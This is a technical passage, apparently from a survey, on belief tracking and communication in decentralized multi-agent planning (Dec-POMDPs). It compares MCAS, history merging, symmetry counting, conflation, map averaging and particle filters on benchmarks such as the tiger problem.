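In the Mars Rover problem, MCAS can lose reward even when the list of beliefs is short. Two rovers move around a 2 × 2 grid of sites, and each sees its own location and whether the experiment there has already been done. In the original version, MCAS matched full sharing at 29.0. When all starting states were equally likely, agent 1's list still held only about two beliefs at its longest, but MCAS earned 19.8, 17 percent less than the 23.9 earned with full sharing, with error margins of only 0.1 to 0.2. Here MCAS got less than half of the improvement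 that full sharing makes over a single leader.

A list of two beliefs takes almost no memory or computing time, so neither can explain the loss. MCAS-α kept the list at one belief and scored 23.9, the same as full sharing. The suggestion therefore left out little information, at most a choice between two beliefs, but agent 1 often needed it to choose a good action.

The loss must come mainly from how agent 1 chooses between the remaining beliefs. The counts are a poor guide to probability, yet agent 1 acts on the belief with the highest count as if the others were impossible. Drilling at a site that needs only a sample ruins it and brings a large penalty. If the two beliefs place the teammate at different sites, the best joint action for one belief could ruin a site if the other is correct.

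A better rule could reduce the loss without extra messages. Agent 1 could weight each belief by how well it fits agent 1's own observations, then choose the joint action with the highest average value over all the remaining beliefs, much as Roth's Q-POMDP rule averages over the leaves of a tree. This rule would choose an action that is reasonable under both beliefs over one that is excellent under one and disastrous under the other. Asmar and Kochenderfer expect better belief selection to shrink the gap between MCAS and MCAS-α. They suggest, for example, choosing the action that minimizes regret over all the estimates.

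### How little the tests show about larger teams

Most tests had two agents, and none had more than four. The only four-agent test was the tiger problem, where suggestions usually identify a teammate's belief exactly. All the reported list lengths are from two-agent problems. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about how the number of combinations grows with team size.

That growth depends on how many beliefs remain for each teammate after the deletions. If one remains for each, there is only one combination regardless of team size, so the good results for vector indices are encouraging for larger teams. In a team of five, two remaining beliefs per teammate give 16 combinations, 17 give about 84,000, and 192 give about 1.4 billion. Nobody has measured how many beliefs would remain in a team of that size.

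In Mars Rover with a uniform start, the loss compared with full sharing was smaller with three rovers (1.4) than with two (4.1). In the 3 × 3 Meeting problem with a uniform start, MCAS lost 0.2 with either two or three agents. These are too few cases to establish a trend, and without the list lengths it is hard to tell whether the lists stayed short or agent 1 chose better from long ones.

Planning in advance is another obstacle to larger tests. Asmar and Kochenderfer found that running MCAS took little computing power, but generating the policies was a challenge because the MPOMDPs grow exponentially with the number of agents. A four-agent tiger team has 81 joint actions and 16 joint observations, and an eight-agent team would have 6,561 and 256. The code that SISL released includes only some of the policies for the published tests because the full set takes up too much memory, so anyone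 who wants to repeat all the experiments has to generate the rest first.

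## Merging beliefs that need not be kept apart

An agent can also shorten its lists without receiving any messages, by merging entries. Merging two entries adds their probabilities, so the list still covers everything that might have happened, whereas deleting an entry discards its probability. Some merges cannot change any later decision, while others save more work but may reduce the team's reward.

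### How much merging the tiger problem allows

Suppose n agents have each listened t times and nobody has opened a door. Someone who knows only that much could describe what the agents may have heard at four levels of detail:

| What to keep | Number of cases | With 3 agents and 10 listens |
|---|---|---|
| Every sound each agent heard, in order | 2ⁿᵗ | 1,073,741,824 |
| How many times each agent heard "left" | (t + 1)ⁿ | 1,331 |
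| The same counts, without recording which agent has which count | C(n + t, n) | 286 |
| The joint belief | nt + 1 | 31 |

C(n + t, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from n + t.

Keeping counts instead of sounds discards the order in which each agent heard them. The order has no effect on the belief, because the tiger has not moved and every sound is equally accurate. A merged entry still needs the total probability of its histories, because the number of possible orders varies. Ten sounds that include five "lefts" can come in 252 orders, while ten "lefts" can come in only one. The order does matter if a teammate reports what it heard at a particular step, or if the agent learns that someone opened a door partway through, because the sounds from before the door opened are no longer evidence about the tiger.

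Going from 1,331 entries to 286 discards which agent has which count. This loses nothing as long as the agents are alike, because every assignment of counts to agents is then equally likely. Suppose one entry holds the counts 7, 7 and 3, and agent 2 reports that it heard "left" seven times. Under this entry, that report had probability 2/3, so the tracker keeps two-thirds of the entry's probability and leaves 7 and 3 for the other two agents. It must then track agent 2 separately.

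The joint belief depends only on the total number of "lefts", so it also discards how they are divided among the agents. With three agents and ten listens, about 155 million histories lead to a joint belief of exactly 0.5. Merging them is safe only if the agents neither act on their private observations nor report them. After two agents have listened twice, six histories lead to a joint belief of 0.5. In two of the six, one agent heard "left" twice and the other heard "right" twice. If agents open a door after hearing the same sound twice, they open different doors in these two histories and the team loses 100. In the other four, both agents listen again and the team loses 2.

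A later report causes a similar difficulty. If agent 2 reports that it heard "left" twice, only one of the six histories remains possible. A tracker that kept only the joint belief could still calculate that it should keep a sixth of the probability, because the six histories are equally likely. It could not do this if it had already used a message or a teammate's silence to rule out some of them.

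Without merging, an agent in the eight-agent tiger team that has listened five times faces 34 billion combinations of its teammates' histories. Merging reduces these to 6⁷ = 279,936 if the agent keeps a count for each teammate, and to 792 if the teammates are interchangeable. Each teammate's list also grows by one entry per step instead of doubling, so after 100 listens it has 101 entries instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

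### Merging histories without loss

The tiger problem is easy to merge by hand because its state stays put while the agents listen. In 2009, Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan published a test that finds safe merges in any Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, give a fuller account. An agent can merge two of its histories, hᵢ and hᵢ′, if

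P(s, h₋ᵢ | hᵢ) = P(s, h₋ᵢ | hᵢ′) for every state s and every set of teammates' histories h₋ᵢ

In other words, the two histories must give agent i the same multi-agent belief. Each set of teammates' histories must have the same probability given either of agent i's histories, and must lead to the same joint belief when combined with either one.

In the tiger problem with a hearing accuracy of 0.7, suppose agent 1 heard "left" and then "right". It assigns probability 0.245 to the tiger being on the left and agent 2 having heard "left" twice. It would assign the same probability if it had heard "right" and then "left", and the other seven entries in its multi-agent belief would match too, so the two histories can be merged. If agent 1 had heard "left" twice, the probability would be 0.414, so that history has to stay separate. Merging leaves each agent with three histories, so there are nine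 pairs instead of 16. The test does not merge these nine pairs into the five joint beliefs, because the agents might act differently in pairs that lead to the same joint belief.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that two histories that pass the test have the same best reply, whatever the teammates do from then on, so some optimal joint policy treats them alike. They also prove that if both histories continue with the same action and observation, the longer histories pass the test too. A planner can therefore extend the merged list instead of starting from every history. At the third listen, an agent's three merged histories become six and then merge into four, compared with eight without merging.

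To test which histories can be merged, the planner compares every pair of an agent's histories across every state and every combination of the teammates' histories. For the tenth listen in the two-agent tiger problem, this takes up to about 32,000 comparisons of numbers if the planner extends the merged list, and about 4.3 billion if it starts from all 1,024 histories.

Merging can greatly reduce planning time. For four steps of the standard tiger problem, an optimal planner took 563 seconds without merging and 0.27 seconds with it. For five steps, it took 21 seconds with merging and ran out of memory without it. At the last of the five steps, the planner had to consider an average of 40 pairs of histories instead of 256. There would have been 25 if the agents had done nothing but listen, but some of the other policies that the planner examined allow less merging.

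How many of its histories an agent can merge depends on the problem. In Broadcast Channel, an observation reveals only which joint action the team took, and agents that know the policy can already predict that. So all of an agent's histories merge into one, and the planner solved the problem for 900 steps.

How much the planner can merge also depends on the policy. In a firefighting problem with two agents and three houses, the planner could merge nothing when the agents had five steps, and it had 256 pairs of histories at the last step. With six steps, it averaged ten. The best six-step plan sends both agents to the same house first, which is certain to put out the fire there, so their observations tell them nothing new. The best five-step plan sends them to different houses, where their observations are informative.

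A planner can also merge histories based only on recent observations. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) groups windows of an agent's latest observations and includes a proof that these groups carry forward from one step to the next, as the merged histories do in the exact method.

The exact test is cautious because it must hold for any policy the teammates might follow later. If their policies are already fixed, more histories may have the same best reply. An earlier method by Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues (2005) merges histories whose estimated payoffs are similar. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that this gives no guarantee about the team's reward, because any bound on the error applies only to estimated payoffs.

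### Merging histories that lead to the same actions

In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, MAOP-COMM, every agent keeps the same pool of joint histories, based only on information that the whole team has. At each step, the agents compute a joint policy for the pool. If the policy gives two of an agent's histories the same future plan, the agents merge them by keeping one at random and discarding the other. They all use the same random seed, so they all keep the same one.

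Wu and colleagues prove that if the policies at each step are optimal, merging histories with the same policy does not make later steps worse. A policy specifies an action for every sequence of future observations. If two histories have the same optimal policy now, they will still have the same one after the same further observations, so the agent never needs to know which history occurred.

The practical version does not meet the theorem's condition. Finding the optimal future policy is as hard as solving the whole problem, so the algorithm looks only a few steps ahead and estimates the value of the remaining steps. The published implementation looks one step ahead, so it merges two histories whenever the agent's next action is the same for both, even if the later actions should differ.

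In the tiger problem, merging beliefs that lead to the same next action can lose information an agent needs later. After one listen at an accuracy of 0.7, each agent should listen again whatever it heard, so this rule merges "left" with "right". If the agent then hears "left", it cannot tell whether it has heard "left" twice, which gives a belief of 0.845 that the tiger is on the left, or "left" once and "right" once, which gives 0.5.

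In return, the pool of history pairs stops growing. An agent keeps at most one history per action, and the next observation multiplies that number by |Ωᵢ|. In box pushing, with four actions and five observations, each agent has at most 20 histories, so the pool has at most 400 pairs, however long the agents go without communicating.

To catch bad merges, each agent checks how probable its latest observation was under the pool. If the probability is below a threshold, set at 0.01 in the tests, the agent asks to communicate. The agents then exchange their histories, and the true joint history replaces the pool. If the channel is busy, they can carry on and communicate later.

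This check works only when a mistake leads to a surprising observation. In the standard tiger problem, the least likely pair of sounds, with both agents hearing the tiger on the wrong side, has a probability of 0.0225, so the agents would never communicate at a threshold of 0.01, however wrong the pool was. Wu and colleagues did not test the tiger problem because they wanted problems with more observations.

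The experiments compared MAOP-COMM with the sampled version of Dec-Comm, which represents the possible joint beliefs with 100 random samples. The percentages show how often the agents communicated.

| Problem | Steps | MAOP-COMM | Sampled Dec-Comm | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 10 | 67.5 (10.5%) | 85.2 (67.9%) | 109.3 |
| Box pushing | 20 | 99.3 (11.5%) | 136.8 (83.5%) | 222.5 |
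| Box pushing | 50 | 230.5 (12.8%) | 233.3 (71.0%) | 441.5 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 442.0 (12.3%) | 296.5 (59.9%) | 880.5 |
| Meeting in a 3 × 3 grid | 100 | 17.1 (12.1%) | 14.9 (78.2%) | 24.7 |
| Soccer on a 3 × 3 grid | 100 | 1,679.5 (26.9%) | 1,044.4 (70.7%) | 1,808.2 |

MAOP-COMM used far fewer messages, but it earned less reward in box pushing over 10, 20 and 50 steps. Wu and colleagues count the 50-step test as a win, although their results show a narrow loss. MAOP-COMM also earned 0.1 less in Broadcast Channel over 20 steps, where neither method sent any messages. Each figure is an average over only 20 runs, reported without a margin of error, so the small differences could be chance.

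In box pushing, the agents can go for a small box or the large one, and looking one step ahead is a poor way to choose between them. Agents that merged histories but never communicated averaged a reward of −16 over 100 steps, compared with 442 when they could communicate. Communication therefore compensated for errors caused by the merging and the short lookahead. A higher threshold would trigger more messages, and Wu and colleagues expect it to raise the reward in box pushing.

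### Merging beliefs that are close together

Asmar and Kochenderfer merge beliefs instead of histories. They measure the distance between two beliefs by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the tiger problem, beliefs of 0.70 and 0.69 that the tiger is on the left are 0.02 apart, because the probabilities that it is on the right also differ by 0.01. If a new belief is within δ of one already in the list, the agent drops the new belief and adds its count to the closest belief in the list.

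A result that they credit to Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007) limits how much the values of two such beliefs can differ:

|V(b) − V(b′)| ≤ δ · Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)

Here Rₘₐₓ is the size of the largest reward or penalty and γ is the discount factor. We can derive the bound from alpha vectors. No entry in an alpha vector can be larger in magnitude than Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ), the total if the largest reward came at every step. If we follow the best plan for b at b′ instead, its value changes by at most the largest entry times the distance between the beliefs. The best plan at b′ is at least as good, so the optimal value at b′ is lower than at b by at most this amount. The same argument works from b′ to b.

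In the tiger problem the largest penalty is 101 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 1,010 × δ. The distance δ also limits the length of the list, because the beliefs the agent keeps must all be at least δ apart.

| δ | Largest possible difference in value | Most beliefs the list can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 200,001 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 2,001 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 201 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 21 |

A team that shares everything earns about 59.5 in this problem, so the bound in the first row is reassuringly small, but the one in the last row is too large to be useful. Asmar and Kochenderfer set δ to 0.00001, so they merge little more than beliefs that are identical apart from rounding. The number of beliefs that can be δ apart grows exponentially with the number of states, so a small δ no longer keeps the list short in larger problems.

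Their algorithm therefore also needs its cap of 200 beliefs. When a list exceeds the cap, the agent repeatedly removes whichever of the two closest beliefs has the lower count, however far apart they are. The bound still applies to each merge, but with the actual distance in place of δ, so it may be too large to be useful.

The bound also applies only to the values of two beliefs for an agent that acts alone or a team that shares everything, whereas the coordinator in MCAS uses its list to check teammates' suggestions. Suppose two very close beliefs lie on either side of a boundary between "listen" and "open". Their values are almost equal, but a teammate would suggest a different action at each. If the coordinator has merged them and kept the wrong one, the teammate's next suggestion makes it delete the entry, and the list no longer contains any belief close to the true one.

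Even merging identical beliefs can lose information. Oliehoek and colleagues note that a single agent can safely merge two histories that give it the same belief, but an agent in a team may not be able to. Suppose agent 2 heard one sound and then somebody opened a door. Its belief is 0.5 whichever sound it heard, but the probability that agent 1 heard "left" is 0.58 if agent 2 heard "left" and 0.42 if it heard "right". The difference matters if agent 1's policy still depends on the earlier sound, but not for predicting suggestions in MCAS, which depend only on the teammate's belief.

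### Giving each agent a fixed number of beliefs

A planner can fix the number of beliefs and look for the best way to merge them, instead of choosing a distance and accepting however many beliefs remain. In *Point Based Value Iteration with Optimal Belief Compression for Dec-POMDPs*, MacDermed and Isbell (2013) give each agent a small set of labels and make the choice of label part of the policy.

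MacDermed and Isbell split every time step into two. In the first half, the agent acts according to its label and receives an observation. In the second half, it chooses which label to carry into the next step, based on the old label and the observation. This second choice earns no reward and changes nothing in the environment. If two histories lead to the same label, the agent can never tell them apart again. The planner chooses the labels and the actions together to maximize the team's reward, so it merges histories where doing so loses the least reward. They call the result optimal but not lossless compression.

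They solved six benchmark problems with different numbers of labels per agent:

| Problem | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 labels | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −20.0 | 4.6 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Broadcast Channel | 9.27 | 9.27 | 9.27 | 9.1 |
| Recycling robots | 26.3 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Meeting in a 2 × 2 grid | 5.27 | 6.84 | 6.98 | 6.89 |
| Box pushing | 127.2 | 223.9 | 224.1 | 149.9 |
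| Wireless Networking | −208.0 | −167.1 | not reported | −175.4 |

With one label, an agent remembers nothing and does the same thing at every step. In the tiger problem, its best policy is then to listen forever, which is worth −20. Three labels were enough to match the best known result, and four or five did not improve on it. MacDermed and Isbell take this as strong evidence that their policies are near-optimal, and suggest that the field needs benchmarks that require richer beliefs.

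If its teammates follow policies of this kind, a tracking agent can replace their full histories with a distribution over the state and their labels. For a team of n agents with three labels each, this distribution has |S| · 3ⁿ⁻¹ entries. In the tiger problem that is six entries for a team of two and 4,374 for a team of eight, however long the team runs.

Computing such a policy is much harder. The planner works with |S| · (|Ω| + 1)ⁿ · ℓⁿ states, where ℓ is the number of labels. For a problem with 100 states, five observations and three labels, that is 32,400 states for two agents, 583,200 for three and about 10.5 million for four. The Mars Rover problem did not fit in 8 GB of memory even with two agents. Fixing the number of labels therefore keeps the number of planner states from growing over time, but it still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

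### Counting interchangeable agents

If many agents are alike, a planner can slow the problem's growth with team size. In *Lifting DecPOMDPs for Nanoscale Systems*, Braun, Fischer and colleagues (2021) considered medical systems in which thousands of DNA-based devices of a few types work together to detect or treat a disease. They proposed sorting the agents into groups and recording only how many in each group take each action or receive each observation. Suppose 12 identical agents each choose between two actions, and eight choose the first. There are 495 ways to pick the eight, all with the same outcome, so the model needs one entry instead of 495.

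Merging beliefs by symmetry requires the agents in a group to have the same possible actions and observations. Swapping two agents' actions or observations must also leave the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the reward unchanged. The tiger problem meets both conditions.

Counting shrinks the model but can make planning harder. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, trace the problem to policies that map counts of observations to counts of actions. A policy needs a branch for every observation that might come next. An agent in the tiger problem hears one of two sounds, so its policy has two branches. A group of n agents can hear "left" from zero to n times, so a policy for the group has n + 1 branches. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of branches, and therefore with the number of agents.

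Such policies also use information that no single agent has. Under one of them, both agents open a door if both heard "left" and listen if only one heard it. They could not follow it without communicating.

Karabulut and Braun instead give each agent a policy that depends on its own observations, and they count how many agents follow each policy. In the tiger problem, each policy then has two branches per step instead of n + 1. The table shows both kinds of counting for two-step policies in the tiger problem, where each agent has 27 policies to choose from.

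| Agents | No counting | Counting actions and observations | Counting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 729 | 1,296 | 378 |
| 4 | 531,441 | 11.4 million | 27,405 |
| 12 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 billion |

Karabulut and Braun give both 216 and 1,296 for the middle method with two agents. The larger number is right, because there are six possible action counts for the first step and six for each of three branches, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296.

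Proofs show that using counting policies does not lower the best expected reward, and that the number of joint policies and the time to evaluate one grow only polynomially with the number of agents if everything else stays fixed. The only other support for the method is a worked tiger example, with no timed tests.

Polynomial growth can still be very fast, because the exponent includes the number of policies available to each agent, which grows extremely quickly with the horizon. In the tiger problem, it rises from 27 for two steps to about 14 million for four. Counting also cannot reduce the number of joint policies by more than a factor of n!, the number of ways to order the n agents. That factor is 2 for 2 agents and 479 million for 12. With three steps, 12 agents have about 10⁴⁰ joint policies without counting and about 2.6 × 10³¹ with it.

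## Estimating the joint belief without listing every combination

Merging shortens each teammate's list, but the tracking agent still has to combine the lists. It can avoid this by estimating the joint belief from its teammates' beliefs instead of their histories, from a random sample of histories, or with a trained neural network. Some of these estimates make the team overconfident, and others make it underconfident.

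### Multiplying the agents' beliefs

Conflation multiplies several distributions state by state and rescales the result to sum to one. Hill (2008), in *Conflations of Probability Distributions*, proposed it for combining independent experiments that measure the same quantity, such as a physical constant. Asmar and Kochenderfer use it to combine the coordinator's own belief with one possible belief for each teammate:

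b̂(s) = η · b₁(s) · b₂(s) · … · bₙ(s)

Suppose two agents in the tiger problem have each heard "left" once, with a hearing accuracy of 0.7. Each assigns probability 0.7 to the tiger being on the left. Multiplying these beliefs gives 0.49 for the left and 0.09 for the right, and rescaling gives 0.845 for the left, which is the exact joint belief. Hill pictures this as drawing a state from each agent's belief independently and keeping only the draws in which all the agents agree. The conflation is the distribution of the remaining draws.

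An average of the two beliefs would stay at 0.7. Hill and Miller (2010), in *How to Combine Independent Data Sets for the Same Quantity*, object to averaging for this reason. If two laboratories independently get nearly the same result, the combined result should be more certain than either one alone, but an average doesn't reflect their agreement. The same applies to agents that listen separately. But agents can also agree because they started with the same information, and conflation treats both kinds of agreement the same way.

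### When the product is exact

Suppose the state never changes and the agents' observations are independent given the state. Let p(s) be the *prior*, the belief that all the agents started with, and let Lᵢ(s) be the probability of everything agent i has observed if the state is s. Leaving out the rescaling constants, Bayes' rule gives

- agent i's own belief: p(s) · Lᵢ(s)
- the joint belief: p(s) · L₁(s) · … · Lₙ(s)
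- the conflation: p(s)ⁿ · L₁(s) · … · Lₙ(s)

Conflation counts the prior n times instead of once, so dividing it by p(s)ⁿ⁻¹ and rescaling gives the exact joint belief. If the prior is uniform, conflation is already exact because the division only changes the scale. Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues (2022) derive the same correction for distributed sensors in *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors*, and warn that skipping it does the most harm when there are many agents or the prior is very informative.

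The tiger problem starts with an even prior, so the error does not appear there. Suppose instead that both agents initially assign probability 0.9 to the tiger being on the left, and both hear it on the right.

| | Tiger left | Tiger right | Belief in "left" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's own belief | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Exact joint belief | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 | 0.62 |
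| Conflation | 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.0729 | 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 | 0.94 |

Both agents heard evidence against "left", but conflation counts the prior twice and so raises the belief in "left" from 0.9 to 0.94. At that belief, opening the right-hand door together seems to be worth about +16 in the next step. At the correct belief of 0.62 it is worth about −6, so the team should listen again, which is worth −2.

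The error appears even before the agents observe anything. If four agents all start with a belief of 0.9 and none has heard a sound, the joint belief is 0.9, but conflation gives 0.9998.

Asmar and Kochenderfer chose conflation partly because Hill proves that it minimizes the largest loss of Shannon information, a standard measure of how surprising an event is, when one distribution replaces several. The theorem does not account for how much information the agents' distributions have in common, so it does not rule out counting the prior twice.

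An agent can make the correction with little computation if it knows the prior. *Decentralized Online Ensembles of Gaussian Processes for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes another method, in which each of N agents starts with the prior raised to the power 1/N, so that the product contains the whole prior once. In the example above, each agent would start at 0.75 instead of 0.9 and hold a belief of 0.56 after hearing "right". The product of the two is 0.62, which is correct. However, the agent's real belief is 0.79, so in a team like the one in MCAS, an agent that also acts on its belief or uses it to suggest actions would have to store both values.

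Conflation counts observations that several agents share more than once, as it does a shared prior. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) covers rules that raise each belief to a power before multiplying them, and points out that the right power can be negative for an agent with few private observations. Suppose all three agents in a tiger problem hear an announcement that someone heard "left", and agents 2 and 3 each also hear "left" privately. Their beliefs that the tiger is on the left are 0.7, 0.845 and 0.845. The team has heard three distinct sounds, so the exact joint belief is 0.927, but conflation counts the announcement three times and gives 0.986. Agent 1's belief contains only the announcement, so multiplying the other two beliefs and dividing by agent 1's (raising it to the power −1) removes the extra copy and gives 0.927.

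### When the state changes

When the state changes over time, the agent first has to update the prior by predicting the current state distribution from the starting belief and the joint actions so far, without any observations. It then divides by this prediction instead of the starting belief. Every agent that knows the joint actions can compute the prediction.

The problem is harder when the state can change, because dividing by the correct prior no longer gives the exact joint belief. Suppose the prior is even and both agents hear "left", but the tiger then switches doors with probability 0.2. Each agent's belief in "left" falls from 0.7 to 0.62, and the joint belief falls from 0.845 to 0.71. Conflating the two agents' beliefs gives 0.73 instead, and dividing by the prior doesn't correct this because the prior is still even.

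The difference comes from the order of two operations. After the move, the exact joint belief in state s′ is proportional to

Σₛ T(s′ | s) · p(s) · L₁(s) · L₂(s)

Conflation instead multiplies two sums, Σₛ T(s′ | s) · p(s) · L₁(s) and Σₛ T(s′ | s) · p(s) · L₂(s), which is not the same as summing the products. In the tiger example, each agent doubts its evidence partly because the tiger may have moved. A single move would make both agents wrong together, but conflation treats it as two independent sources of error, so it wrongly lets the agents' agreement remove that doubt.

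The error is small with two agents but grows with the size of the team. If eight agents all hear "left" before the tiger's possible move, conflation gives a probability of 0.98 that the tiger is on the left. The joint belief cannot be higher than 0.8, because even a tiger that was certainly on the left has a 20 percent chance of being on the right now. Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues mention this dependence, which engineers call shared process noise, as a difficulty separate from counting data more than once.

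Agents that exchange their beliefs before every move avoid the problem. They conflate 0.7 with 0.7 to get 0.845, then apply the move to get 0.71. An agent that has tracked its teammates' beliefs separately for several steps can no longer do this.

### What conflation saves, and what it costs

Conflation estimates the joint belief from the agents' current beliefs, so the tracker does not need to store a joint belief for each combination between steps. With 100 states and 200 entries per list, each agent in a team of five stores 640 kB of lists instead of 1.28 TB of joint beliefs.

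The selection routine in MCAS still goes through every combination at each step, and checks whether each new estimate is within a small distance of one it already has. Conflating one combination for five agents takes about 400 multiplications, compared with about 10,100 for an exact update. At a billion multiplications per second, exact updates would take 4.5 hours and conflation would take about 11 minutes.

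The check for duplicates can take longer than the conflation. If few estimates coincide, the routine keeps almost all of them until it picks one, and it compares each new estimate with all the earlier ones. For three agents with 200 entries per list, that is up to 800 million comparisons of 100 numbers each. At a billion subtractions per second, these would take up to 80 seconds, while exact updates for the same team take 0.4 seconds. The published tests had short lists or only two agents, so the check never became a burden.

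An agent could skip the loop by averaging each teammate's list first and conflating the averages. After one listen in the tiger problem, agent 2's two possible beliefs, 0.7 and 0.3, average to 0.5. Conflating that with agent 1's belief of 0.7 gives 0.7 again, so agent 1 learns nothing about whether their sounds matched.

Asmar and Kochenderfer measured the error of conflation separately from the error of guessing beliefs. They simulated a team that conflates the agents' true beliefs and follows the full-sharing policy, and compared it with a team that computes the exact joint belief. The two teams had the same score to one decimal place in 13 of the 20 scenarios, including all three versions of the tiger problem, where the conditions for exactness hold.

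The widest relative gap was in Meeting in a 2 × 2 grid with a uniform start, where conflation scored 5.3 and the exact joint belief 5.8, with error margins of 0.2 each. MCAS and MCAS-α also scored 5.3 there, so the whole loss comes from conflation rather than from the lists of possible beliefs. The conditions for exactness fail because the robots' positions change at every step. They also fail in the 3 × 3 version, but conflation did not reduce the reward there, since an error in the belief reduces the reward only if it changes the team's action.

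A more direct test would compare the team's probabilities with how often the states are true. If states the team gives a probability of 0.94 are true only 62 percent of the time, the team is counting something twice.

### Averaging beliefs when communication is patchy

In *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging*, Abdelnaby, Honor and Leahy (2026) combine beliefs by averaging. Two or three agents search a grid for a hidden target. Each agent keeps a map of the probability that the target is in each cell, and at each step its sensor reports, with some chance of error, whether the target is in the agent's own cell. The agents lose contact for a fixed number of steps, then merge their maps, and each continues from the merged map.

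Abdelnaby and colleagues look for the merged map that is closest to the maps of the N agents. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two versions of the problem, each with a simple solution. One is the arithmetic mean, which averages the probabilities in each cell. The other is the geometric mean, which multiplies them after raising each to the power 1/N and then rescales the result. Merging takes a number of operations proportional to N times the number of cells.

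They call these solutions exact because each one minimizes the divergence exactly, but neither generally equals the joint belief. The table shows the belief that the tiger is on the left under each rule, for the tiger problem with a hearing accuracy of 0.7.

| Case | Exact joint belief | Conflation | Conflation divided by the prior | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even prior, both hear "left" | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
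| Prior 0.9, both hear "right" | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Prior 0.9, one hears each side | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Even prior, both hear "left", then the tiger switches doors with probability 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The means never count the prior twice, but they give too little weight to private evidence. On a search map, the arithmetic mean can also undo what an agent has found out. Suppose a map has four cells and the sensors are perfect. Agent 1 has found cell 1 empty and agent 2 has found cell 2 empty, so the target must be in cell 3 or cell 4. The arithmetic mean still leaves a third of the probability on cells 1 and 2, because it averages each agent's map with the map of an agent that has not looked in the same cell.

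Abdelnaby and colleagues propose visit-weighted merging, which reduces this error. For each cell, it weights each agent's map in proportion to one plus the number of times that agent has visited the cell. In the four-cell example, the probability left on the two empty cells falls from a third to a quarter, and it keeps falling if the agents revisit those cells.

In 32,400 simulated searches with a limit of 2,500 steps, the arithmetic mean found the target 86.2 percent of the time, visit-weighted merging 85.7 percent and the geometric mean 75.3 percent. Solving the same two minimization problems with approximate numerical software did worse, at 61.7 and 74.0 percent. The software does not allow a probability below about 0.00001, and on a grid of 10,000 cells these minimum values add up to a tenth of the total probability.

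Visit weighting had the clearest advantage with bad sensors. When the sensors gave false alarms 20 percent of the time and missed targets 30 percent of the time, it succeeded in 88.0 percent of searches, compared with 77.4 percent for the arithmetic mean, and needed 955 steps on average instead of 1,191. With better sensors, the two methods had similar success rates, although visit weighting usually found the target sooner.

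These results don't show that averaging is better than multiplying, because the agents' updates ignore the target's movement, even though the target moves in three of the four test patterns. When an agent with a perfect sensor finds a cell empty, it sets the cell's probability to zero, and its own updates keep it there even if the target later enters the cell. The arithmetic mean can restore a positive probability from a teammate's map, but the geometric mean, like any product, keeps it at zero. This probably helps explain why the arithmetic mean did so much better than the geometric mean, and why it succeeded less often with perfect sensors (85.9 percent) than with slightly faulty ones (96.5 percent).

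For a target that stays still, multiplying the agents' maps and dividing by the last map they had in common gives the exact joint belief. It takes about as much computation as the five methods tested, none of which uses this calculation. Comparing the averages with this product would show how much information they lose. In a search, that loss would cause agents to go back to cells a teammate has already cleared.

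### Sampling histories

Unlike the rules above, which start from the agents' beliefs, a *particle filter* starts from histories, as exact reconstruction does. It keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen histories, called particles.

A set of particles can replace the tree of possible joint beliefs in Dec-Comm. Each particle holds one joint history and its joint belief. After each joint action a, the agent samples one joint observation o for each particle from P(o | b, a), where b is the particle's belief, and updates b by Bayes' rule. The fraction of particles with a given joint belief is the estimate of that belief's probability. All the agents must draw the same particles, for example by using the same random seed. With 100 particles, this takes 100 belief updates per step, regardless of how many agents there are or how long they go without communicating.

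The accuracy of an average over the particles depends on the number of particles, not directly on the number of possible histories. If a joint belief has probability 0.3, the estimate from 100 particles is typically off by about 0.05. Particles represent rare histories poorly, and after a long silence every individual history is rare. After two agents have each listened ten times, the most probable of the million joint histories has a probability of about 0.0004, so 100 particles have a 4 percent chance of including it.

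A missing history often does no harm, since many histories lead to the same belief. But it matters when an agent uses its own observations. Suppose agent 1 has heard "left" seven times and "right" three times, in a particular order. If it deletes every particle that contradicts this sequence, there is an 89 percent chance that none of the 100 will remain. Even if a few remain, its estimate of the best action would depend on those few random draws.

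Wu, Zilberstein and Chen identify a problem of this kind with Dec-Comm: an agent may communicate unnecessarily if the sample does not contain the true joint belief. In their tests on the Meeting problem, the version with 100 particles communicated in 65 to 78 percent of steps, depending on the length of the run. In the three longer sets of runs, it still earned slightly less reward than a version of their own algorithm that never communicated (14.9 compared with 15.3 over 100 steps).

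The tests don't show whether sampling was the cause. Using more than 100 particles made no substantial difference to the reward and took noticeably longer, but Wu, Zilberstein and Chen do not report whether the agents communicated less. They also cite an earlier finding that Dec-Comm performs about equally well with the exact tree and with a large enough sample, which suggests that Dec-Comm's communication rule may be responsible instead. However, the exact tree can only be tested over short silences, when sampling is easiest.

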